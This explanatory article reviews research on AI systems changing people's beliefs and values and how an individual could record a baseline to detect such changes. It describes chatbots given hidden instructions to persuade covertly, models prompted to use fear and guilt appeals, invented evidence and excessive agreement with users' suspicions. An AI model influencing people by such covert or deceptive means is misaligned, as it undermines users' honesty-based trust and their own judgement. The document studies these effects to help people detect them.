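# Detecting and reversing AI manipulation of a person's beliefs and values

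## What AI manipulation is and what would prove it

AI manipulation is when an AI system influences a person by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness in their judgement, often without the person noticing. It can be deliberate, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to win a victim's trust. It can also be unplanned, as when a companion app trained to keep users talking ends up feeding their mistaken beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, says that many laboratory experiments have found that people change their beliefs after talking with AI systems, but that evidence from outside the laboratory remains limited.

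Those experiments mostly measure averages over hundreds or thousands of people. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has manipulated them or a relative has the harder task of showing that one person's thinking has changed, that the AI caused the change, and that it did so by improper means. They then have to find out whether the change can be undone. All of this is easier with a baseline, a record of the person's beliefs, attitudes and values from before the influence began, but few people have one.

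### Beliefs, attitudes and values

Ana, an invented user, talks to a chatbot every day. At the start, she rates her confidence that her water company is hiding contamination at 40 out of 100. The evidence for the claim is weak. Two months later, she rates her confidence at 54.

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as Ana's view of the company's honesty, and researchers usually measure confidence in it on a scale from 0 to 100. An attitude is how far a person is for or against something, such as the city taking over the company. A value is a principle that guides a person's judgements across many situations. If Ana prizes honesty above convenience, that will affect how she judges the water company, her friends and her employer. One of these can change without the others changing. Ana could become 14 points more suspicious of the company and still oppose a takeover, and neither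 fact would reveal much about her values.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and learning

If Ana asks the chatbot for the legal limit on lead in drinking water, gets the right figure and compares it with a test of her own tap, that is ordinary learning, because nobody steered her towards a conclusion. If the chatbot instead argues openly that the company has a motive to hide bad results, and cites court records she can look up, that is persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by any communication, including open argument. It becomes manipulation if the chatbot invents the court records, or tells Ana that anyone who cared about her neighbours would stop asking for proof. Coercion narrows a person's options by force or threat, and may leave their beliefs unchanged. An AI agent would be coercing Ana if it threatened to publish her private messages unless she signed a petition against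 the company.

Manipulation is hard to distinguish from honest persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, distinguishes them by whether the person gets to scrutinize the influence. Persuasion can offer reasons that a person weighs consciously, whereas manipulation often prevents this by hiding the influencer's purpose or playing on emotion. Philosophers have tried defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes cases that are difficult for each of these definitions. For example, a teenager can nag for a phone without hiding anything, peer pressure can work without creating any false beliefs, and misdirection can work without pressure.

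Manipulation can be defined as either deception or the exploitation of weakness, which is close to a definition the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. This definition covers both forged documents and guilt trips but doesn't explain what they have in common. That is probably acceptable for proving manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anne Barnhill's argument that in applied ethics, identifying the specific feature that prompted a complaint often matters more than agreeing on a definition. A charge against Ana's chatbot is much easier to check if the accuser identifies the invented court record.

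Intent is another difficulty when the influencer is a machine. A program that tries many versions of a message and keeps whichever sells most may settle on tactics that people would call manipulative in a human salesperson. Some philosophers call this manipulation without intent, some deny that it is manipulation, and others look for carelessness in the system or its designer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates intent from incentives, covertness and harm, so an investigator can ask whether a system has an incentive to change people without first deciding whether it intends to. A recommendation system, for instance, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. The definition used for Ana's case does not require intent, because an invented court record misleads her whatever is happening inside the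 software.

### Change without manipulation, manipulation without change

The size of a change in belief is a poor guide to its cause. If a regulator published damning test results and the chatbot summarised them accurately, Ana might go from 40 to 95 without being manipulated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which conversations with an AI lowered confidence in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points on average, a larger change than in Ana's original case. The report calls this arguably beneficial persuasion.

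An attempt at manipulation can fail to change a person's views. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the best evidence of how loosely attempts and results are connected. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards slanted towards one side, while the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them in one direction. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and in the other half gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

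In the policy conversations, another AI model checked every response for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. These cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had told the model to manipulate and in 8.8% when they had not. Both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other on any policy outcome. In the finance and health studies, the instruction to manipulate did affect some outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, perhaps because they put people off or because the model used them when someone was already resisting. The correlation is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

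Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of manipulative cues the model's propensity, and the resulting change its "persuasive efficacy". They chose "persuasive" because a conversation may contain honest arguments as well as manipulative cues, and the measured change may reflect both.

### Improper means and distorted outcomes

Those two measurements rest on a definition centred on means. For Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to reflect, while manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens their capacity to reason. On this view, the process of manipulation is always harmful, but the outcome adds further harm only if the manipulation succeeds and the new belief or behaviour goes against the person's interests. The company's public summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), more narrowly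 defines harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. It contrasts an AI that gives facts for a sound medical decision with one that uses fear to push someone into a damaging one. If an invented court record happened to lead Ana to a sensible decision, it would count as manipulation under the research paper's definition but not under the summary's.

Another approach starts from where the person ends up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions are out of line with their values. Their illustration is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

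- A chatbot leads the person to believe that the land is degraded scrub, when it is a forest with endangered species. The belief about reality is wrong.
- The person knows what the forest is, but the conversation presses them, without their realising it, into the view that economic needs should override protecting it. The value judgement is inauthentic.
- The person knows the facts and still wants to protect the forest, but asks the AI to draft a public comment, and the draft misstates their position. The action does not match the values.

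A change in behaviour or the loss of a skill does not by itself meet this definition. Someone who stops navigating by the stars because they have GPS is no worse at seeing the world accurately or acting on what they care about. "Authentic" is the difficult word in the definition because it presupposes a theory of which values are really a person's own.

Transcripts seldom show what a user's own values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes what patients understand about their own health. That position creates the potential for harm, but actual harm depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They count actual disempowerment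 only when the conversation contains some sign of it, such as a user regretting that they sent a message the AI wrote.

The two definitions can classify the same conversation in opposite ways. If Ana's chatbot makes an honest mistake about a test result and she believes it, her picture of reality is distorted, but nobody has deliberately bypassed her reasoning. If it invents a document to support a true claim, it manipulates her into a more accurate belief. A third case, which may be more common than either, is an AI agreeing too readily with what the user already suspects. This was the most frequent source of distorted beliefs in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined. The Google DeepMind study does not include such agreement among its eight cues, so a chatbot that took Ana from 40 to 54 by telling her every evening how perceptive she was could score zero for manipulation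 in that study.

### The claims behind a finding of manipulation

To say that an AI manipulated Ana, and that somebody should do something about it, is to make several claims at once:

1. Ana changed. This needs a baseline and a later measurement of the same belief.
2. The change exceeds noise. People give slightly different answers to the same question on different days, so 40 and 54 might reflect one steady opinion.
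3. The AI caused the change. Ana also read the news and talked to her neighbours during those two months.
4. The means were manipulative. Evidence for this has to come mainly from the conversations themselves.
5. Ana is worse off, or would object if she knew how the change came about.

Many philosophers would drop the last claim from the definition of manipulation, because manipulation can benefit its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. But if Ana is no worse off and does not mind when she knows everything, there is little reason to reverse anything.

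Uncertainty builds up along the chain. An investigator who is 80% sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 33% sure of all five together (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Judging the size and cause of a change takes some basic statistics. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. If answers average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, roughly two thirds of them will usually fall between 30 and 70. A confidence interval is a range that shows how precise an estimate is, and the method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A randomised control group consists of people chosen at random to go without the influence under study, so any difference from the other participants that is larger than chance would explain should come from that influence. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people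 with extreme first scores to give less extreme ones later without any real change. For example, a student who does unusually badly in one exam will probably do better in the next.

If the standard deviation were 20, Ana's 14-point change would be 0.7 standard deviations. This compares her change with the differences between people, but doesn't measure how much her own answers vary from week to week. Under Akbulut and colleagues' scoring rule, a move across the midpoint of 50 counts as a "flip" in belief if it goes in the direction the AI was pushing, so Ana's change could count as a flip, while a move from 55 to 95 would count only as a strengthened belief. Their control group also read slanted material, so their comparison shows what the conversation added to one-sided text. A control group can only show an average effect, so it can't show how Ana would have changed over the same two months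 without the chatbot.

European law uses a similar chain but applies it to products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions in the European Commission's guidelines. The Act bans an AI practice that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, if the distorted behaviour causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A plausible causal link must connect technique, behaviour and harm. The provider need not have intended the distortion or the harm, and emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate stay legal. Because a manipulative aim and a likely harm are enough, a regulator could act against Ana's chatbot without proving anything about Ana. Her 14 points would probably not interest the regulator unless they led her to do something seriously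 damaging.

The sixth question is what to restore when reversing the change. Suppose that Ana's baseline was 40, but news reports alone would have taken her to 46 by now. Returning her to 40 would also erase six points of change that the chatbot didn't cause, and nobody can observe the 46 directly. If the change is in a belief, Ana can at least look at the evidence on the water supply again and settle on a new figure, but if it is in her values, she has no such evidence to consult.

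## How much AI conversations change beliefs and values

An investigator who suspects that a chatbot changed Ana's mind needs to know how large a change to expect and how quickly it would fade. Studies of large groups of people have found that one open argument with a chatbot can move attitudes by more than ten points out of 100 on average, and that most of this change disappears within months. When a chatbot slipped brief arguments into everyday conversations, attitudes moved by about one point. There is much less evidence on how chatbots change values.

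### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Ana's situation. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, none of the chatbots had instructions about basic income, the subject of the main experiment. The researchers paid people to do tasks such as planning a trip, to get them used to the service and build their trust in it.

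The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person with no conditions. The instruction allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without that instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

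After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412). On the five-point answer scale, these changes are 0.05 and 0.49 points. The covert arguments shifted the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which chance could easily explain, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

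Seven weekly surveys, each with one question on basic income, showed no significant effect in any week and no clear sign that an effect was building up over time.

Only 44% of the covert group heard the chatbot argue the side it had been told to argue, and the whole group averaged 1.2 such conversations per person in eight weeks. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation where the chatbot mentioned basic income at all. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60%.

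Velez and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on the people who heard the argument. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction had raised the share who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction could influence people only through that argument, its effect on those who heard the argument was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.068 standard deviations when calculated from unrounded figures. That is still only about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

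Users in the covert group were slightly more suspicious of the chatbot than the control group was. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company might learn from differences this small that its customers are becoming suspicious, but Ana couldn't use them to tell whether her own chatbot has an agenda.

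The researchers give reasons why the real danger might be smaller or larger than their results suggest. They chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and added features that created openings for the argument. They expect a smaller effect on a more polarised issue. But they deliberately kept their instruction restrained, and a determined company could also train its model to persuade or draw on slanted sources. Its customers might use the product for years rather than weeks. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

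### One open conversation

The effect of the open conversation is in line with larger experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people in Britain had text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after most of them. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI systems moved agreement by about 13 points.

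None of the human groups matched that. Ordinary members of the public moved people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters moved people by 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

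The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

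People were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Ana's impression of the conversation would therefore be weak evidence of whether her chatbot had invented a court record.

AI persuasion also affected how much people gave to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

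Attitudes to well-known politicians are harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The American experiment had over 2,300 participants. Kamala Harris supporters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot.

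The effects were larger where opinions were probably less settled. The change reached double digits when the chatbots argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In Canada, people who talked with a chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked with one supporting his opponent. The equivalent gap for Harris was 3 points. These gaps combine movement in both directions, so they overstate the effect of a single chatbot. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

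### How long the effect lasts

Several teams have followed up with the same people weeks or months later. The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with one of the models, GPT-4o, remained. For the American candidates, roughly a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai.

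Velez and colleagues abandoned a planned second survey on basic income because the first effect was so small, and nobody knows how long either of their basic-income effects lasted. They did follow up on an earlier test, run on the same service during the introductory weeks, in which one chatbot with a hidden instruction argued that social media is good for mental health and another gave a balanced account. The two groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later, and 0.03 by about nine weeks.

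The longest follow-up is from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect remaining |
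|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | about 3 weeks | 58% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, American candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | about 9 weeks | 16%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

These rows cover different people, topics and models, so they don't form a single curve. Still, most of the average effect of one conversation fades without any treatment. So if 60% of the effect is gone a month after a remedy, the remedy may have done nothing, unless a comparison group without the remedy kept more of the effect.

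All of these figures describe one conversation, or about a week of conversations in the social media test. None of these studies measured what happens when a person encounters the same argument every week for a year.

### Moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports large and lasting effects on moral judgement, which may be harder to change than attitudes to policies. However, the experiment was much smaller. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight short scenarios were, on a scale from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In four of the conversations the chatbot discussed the scenario and covertly tried to change the rating, and in the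 other four it chatted about a neutral subject, such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the scenarios again about two weeks later.

The chatbot argued for a stricter view of scenarios that someone had rated below 5, and a more lenient view of those rated above 5. A first rating of exactly 5 left the direction to chance. The average ratings were:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
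|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The abstract describes these effects as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The largest standardised effect size is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the main text, and dividing the rise from 3.19 to 4.67 by the pooled standard deviation of those two sets of ratings gives only about 0.95. Researchers can calculate standardised effect sizes in several ways, so the changes in scale points, about 1.5 towards strictness and 0.7 towards leniency, are a safer guide.

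Regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern, because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the control scenarios in their supplement into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below. Just after the conversations, ratings had changed for the scenarios the chatbot argued about but not for the matching controls, so regression probably doesn't explain the immediate effect.

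The two-week effect is less certain, because ratings of the control scenarios that started high had also fallen by then. Teng and colleagues point out that between the end of the conversation and two weeks later, the control ratings fell while the argued-down ratings held steady. But the same pattern would appear if the control ratings were falling toward the argued-down ones. Determining whether the effect lasted would require comparing the first ratings with the two-week ratings in both sets of scenarios, which they don't report.

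Another possible explanation is that spending five minutes thinking about a scenario may make anyone's rating more moderate, whichever way the chatbot argued. The neutral conversations can't rule this out because they were about other subjects. Randomizing the direction of the argument for every scenario would have helped to test it.

Even if the effect is real, it may not be a change in values, because these ratings concern particular cases. Someone could become more tolerant of one manager's favouritism while still caring just as much about fairness. Participants' views on how severely to punish the people in the scenarios changed little and inconsistently, which also suggests that the influence was narrow. The paper's evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is that they found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but someone can like a chatbot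 and still notice that it is steering them.

### Why everyday effects are smaller

In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments. Low exposure explains only part of the difference. If everyone who heard the covert argument because of the hidden instruction had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, so the covert arguments also had much less effect on the people who heard them.

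The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills can include few of the factual claims that seem to make AI persuasive.

Some of the influence may also have faded before the final survey. Velez and colleagues separately analysed people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before that survey. Among those who heard the argument, the estimated effect was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. This is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to increase its effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the assigned argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 for the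 third with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

Attention is probably the biggest difference between a persuasion experiment and daily life. Participants in an experiment have agreed to discuss a subject and expect to be paid. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would otherwise keep up long, demanding political conversations with an AI. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. They add that people who do raise politics tend to be the most engaged and usually have the attitudes that are hardest to change.

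Secrecy seems to matter less than attention. The chatbot in the social media test also hid its purpose, but the researchers paid people to discuss the topic with it. Its effect of 0.17 standard deviations was about five times that of the covert arguments on basic income. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that hiding a chatbot's purpose does not greatly reduce its effect on people who are paying attention.

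Personalisation has so far made little difference to how persuasive chatbots are. In the 2025 experiments, giving the models information about each person's views and background added less than half a point to their effect on average.

Repeated use may matter more, at least for how people regard the chatbot. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal information. With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, found it more competent and became more willing to take its advice.

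After five days, people were less comfortable asking others for advice if their chatbot had no personal information about them or if it remembered earlier conversations. Those whose chatbot had a survey profile of them showed no similar drop in comfort asking friends or experts. Every participant used a chatbot, so some of the changes could come from answering the same questions repeatedly. The researchers didn't measure political beliefs or moral values. But someone in Ana's position who consults a chatbot more and her neighbours less may have fewer chances to hear its claims challenged.

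### People whom the averages miss

A small average can hide large changes in a few people. If one person in fifty had moved 2.5 points on the five-point basic-income scale and nobody else had moved, the average would still have been 0.05. Velez and colleagues don't report such a group, and their experiment wasn't designed to find one. They found larger effects among people who had used the chatbot most before the covert arguments began, although most of the differences between subgroups could have been due to chance.

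Even their heavy users are probably a poor guide to the rare person who talks to a chatbot for hours a day about a single subject. The covert group averaged about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, on whatever subjects they liked. Other studies left out the people who may be most vulnerable. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only adults, and Teng and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a history of mental disorder. Their averages can't show how often an AI contributes to delusions during very long conversations, or how much it can change the beliefs or values of someone who is already unwell.

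Ana's chatbot also encouraged a suspicion she already had. In the basic-income and moral-judgement experiments, the chatbot argued against people's existing views. In the British policy experiments, it argued for a fixed position whether or not the person already agreed. In the American election experiment, talking with a chatbot that favoured their own candidate had little effect on people's preferences, as Science News reports, although it raised their stated likelihood of voting by 2 to 3 points. Committed supporters have little room to become more supportive, but Ana started at 40 out of 100. A six-minute conversation with a committed voter is therefore weak evidence of how two months of nightly agreement could affect her.

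## Recording a person's baseline

Ana would not know that her confidence had risen from 40 to 54 if she hadn't written down the first figure. If she had waited until a relative became worried and then tried to remember her earlier confidence, she might well have given a number close to 54. People whose views have changed often remember always holding the new view, so Ana needs to record her baseline before the influence begins.

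### Memory for past attitudes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how well people can report on their own thinking, describes a 1970 experiment in which the psychologists Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. People who think they freely chose to write such an essay usually move towards the position they argued for, and these people did too. When Bem and McConnell asked them what their attitude had been a week earlier, they reported their new attitude. A control group remembered its earlier attitudes without difficulty.

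Goethals and Reckman (1973) surveyed high school students on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed with each other about busing. A fourth student in each group secretly worked for the researchers and had prepared arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check them. On average, the original supporters remembered opposing busing, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position.

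This finding has held up in a more recent test, though many others from social psychology in that period have been hard to reproduce. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, in a survey with many unrelated questions. Between 6 and 11 weeks later, students with strong views read a text that either supported or opposed their belief. They then rated the belief again and tried to recall their original rating. In the table, 1 means complete conviction on the student's original side and 9 means complete conviction on the other.

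| | Original rating | Rating after reading | Original rating as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing text, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Opposing text, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Supporting text, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Supporting text, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, an investigator who relied on the students' memories would compare 4.02 with 3.58 and find a change of 0.44 points. The written record shows a change of 1.79 points, about four times as much. The second experiment gave almost the same result. Ordinary forgetting and regression to the mean explain part of the error, because students who read a supporting text also remembered their views as about 0.4 points milder than they had been. The error after an opposing text was about three times as large. Students who remembered the text better were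 no better at remembering their earlier beliefs.

Memory doesn't always err in the same way, so an investigator can't apply one standard correction. People often remember their past as more like their present than it was. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of people working from home, found that remembered ratings tended to be closer to people's current ratings than to their original ones. But *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* found errors in opposite directions after the 2024 American election. Harris voters remembered being more optimistic about the result than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic. This may be because people misremember their forecasts in ways that make sense of how they feel now. An investigator would have to know a lot about Ana's feelings to guess which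 way her memory was wrong.

### Defending answers they never gave

People may also fail to recognise their own answers. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) using choice blindness, a technique in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice and see whether the person notices. In two Swedish experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so someone who had answered 75 might see 25.

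Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, but they left about half of the false ones unchanged. Everyone had to say what position the screen showed, and half also had to explain why they held it. Anyone in that half who accepted a false answer was therefore defending a view they had never expressed.

A few minutes later, everyone rated the statements again on paper. Ratings had moved about 12 or 13 points further towards the false position for the altered answers than for the unaltered ones. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These averages include the answers that people had corrected. When people had accepted the false answer, their ratings moved by about 20 points if they had only read it out and 30 if they had also explained it. After a week, these changes had fallen to about 10 and 20 points.

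Strandberg and colleagues conclude that inventing reasons strengthens the new attitude. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main effect, because the difference appears only among accepted answers, and participants themselves determined which answers those were. Across all altered answers, accepted or not, explaining them made no significant difference in either experiment.

These experiments show why a baseline needs protection. Ana might not notice if someone altered her record, and reading the false version could shift her views towards it.

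### What to measure

Nobody can know in advance which of Ana's beliefs a chatbot will affect. Goethals and Reckman asked students about 30 issues, which helped hide the purpose of the survey, and then argued about one, but they knew beforehand which one it would be. If a chatbot could mislead Ana on 300 subjects and picked one at random, a survey covering 30 of them would have a one in ten chance of including it.

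Ana can improve those odds by asking about subjects she expects to discuss with the chatbot, decisions where bad advice would do her serious harm, and topics in which the chatbot's maker or advertisers have a stake. She should also rate how much she trusts the chatbot and the people who might contradict it, since using the chatbot may make her less comfortable asking others for advice.

For most of these questions, a scale from 0 to 100 is better than a yes-or-no answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) argues for recording both the direction and the size of a change, because people can move a long way towards the other side without switching to it. For attitudes, Ana should also rate how sure she is. Her support for a city takeover could stay at 70 out of 100 while she becomes much less certain about it.

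Measuring values requires a different kind of question, because few people can say how much they care about honesty on a scale from 0 to 100. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a series of people in a sentence or two each, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich. The person answering rates how similar they are to each one on a six-point scale, and these ratings give scores for ten values, including security, power, benevolence and independence of thought. Some people say that nearly every portrait resembles them, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each score. The adjusted scores show which values the person ranks above others. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of simulated personalities, cites long-term research that found human values to be stable, so Ana could answer this questionnaire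 less often than the others. The questionnaire may be too broad to detect a small change, such as slightly more tolerance for one kind of dishonesty.

Written reasons can show what a belief is based on. If Ana wrote in her baseline that she suspects the water company because her tap water turned brown in March, and she later cites a court record that doesn't exist, an investigator can search her conversations for mentions of that record.

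A baseline should also include what Ana does. In most of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people's behaviour or physical reactions changed but their descriptions of their feelings did not. In one, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing a calm heartbeat that they thought was their own. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but they did not report feeling less afraid. Ana could note whether she drinks the tap water, whom she asks for advice, and which causes she gives money to. These choices have many causes, so they are better as a check on her ratings than as a substitute.

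### How often to measure

A single session would record Ana's mood that day along with her opinions. Repeating the questions shows how much her answers vary when nothing much has happened, and that variation determines how many repetitions she needs. She may remember her last answers and copy them if the sessions are a day apart, and her views may really have changed if they are months apart.

Weekly sessions are a reasonable compromise. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which surveyed users of AI companions every week about their view of a chatbot, cites earlier research recommending that such studies last at least four weeks. Those studies aim to follow change as it happens, but four weeks would also give Ana several ordinary days to compare.

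She also needs control topics, which are subjects the AI is unlikely to discuss. In the choice-blindness experiments, ratings of the unaltered statements barely changed on average, which made it easier to attribute changes in the other ratings to the false answers. If Ana's control ratings rise as much as her suspicion of the water company, she may just be using the scale differently. The control topics should resemble the others in how strongly she feels about them, so that regression to the mean affects both about equally.

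Control topics are hard to choose for someone who talks to a chatbot about everything. Ana could include more topics than she needs and later drop any that came up in her conversations. Someone who hasn't seen her new ratings should decide which to drop, so that nobody can pick the controls that suit a conclusion.

### What can spoil a baseline

The most common problem will probably be starting late. If Ana first answers the questions after months of heavy use, her record will include any changes the chatbot has already made to her views. It can still help reveal later changes, but it can't show what she thought before she used the chatbot. Old emails, diaries and social media posts may help because they have dates, but people write them for particular readers and rarely say how confident they are.

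The questions can also change the answers. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became more certain and more extreme when they had up to 300 seconds, instead of 60, to think about something. But in their own results, people who explained their real answers once did not noticeably change them. Still, Ana should give all her ratings before she writes any reasons, and should write reasons for only some of the statements. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* took a related precaution, asking for beliefs and confidence before the other survey questions so that people would have those ratings less in mind when the conversation began.

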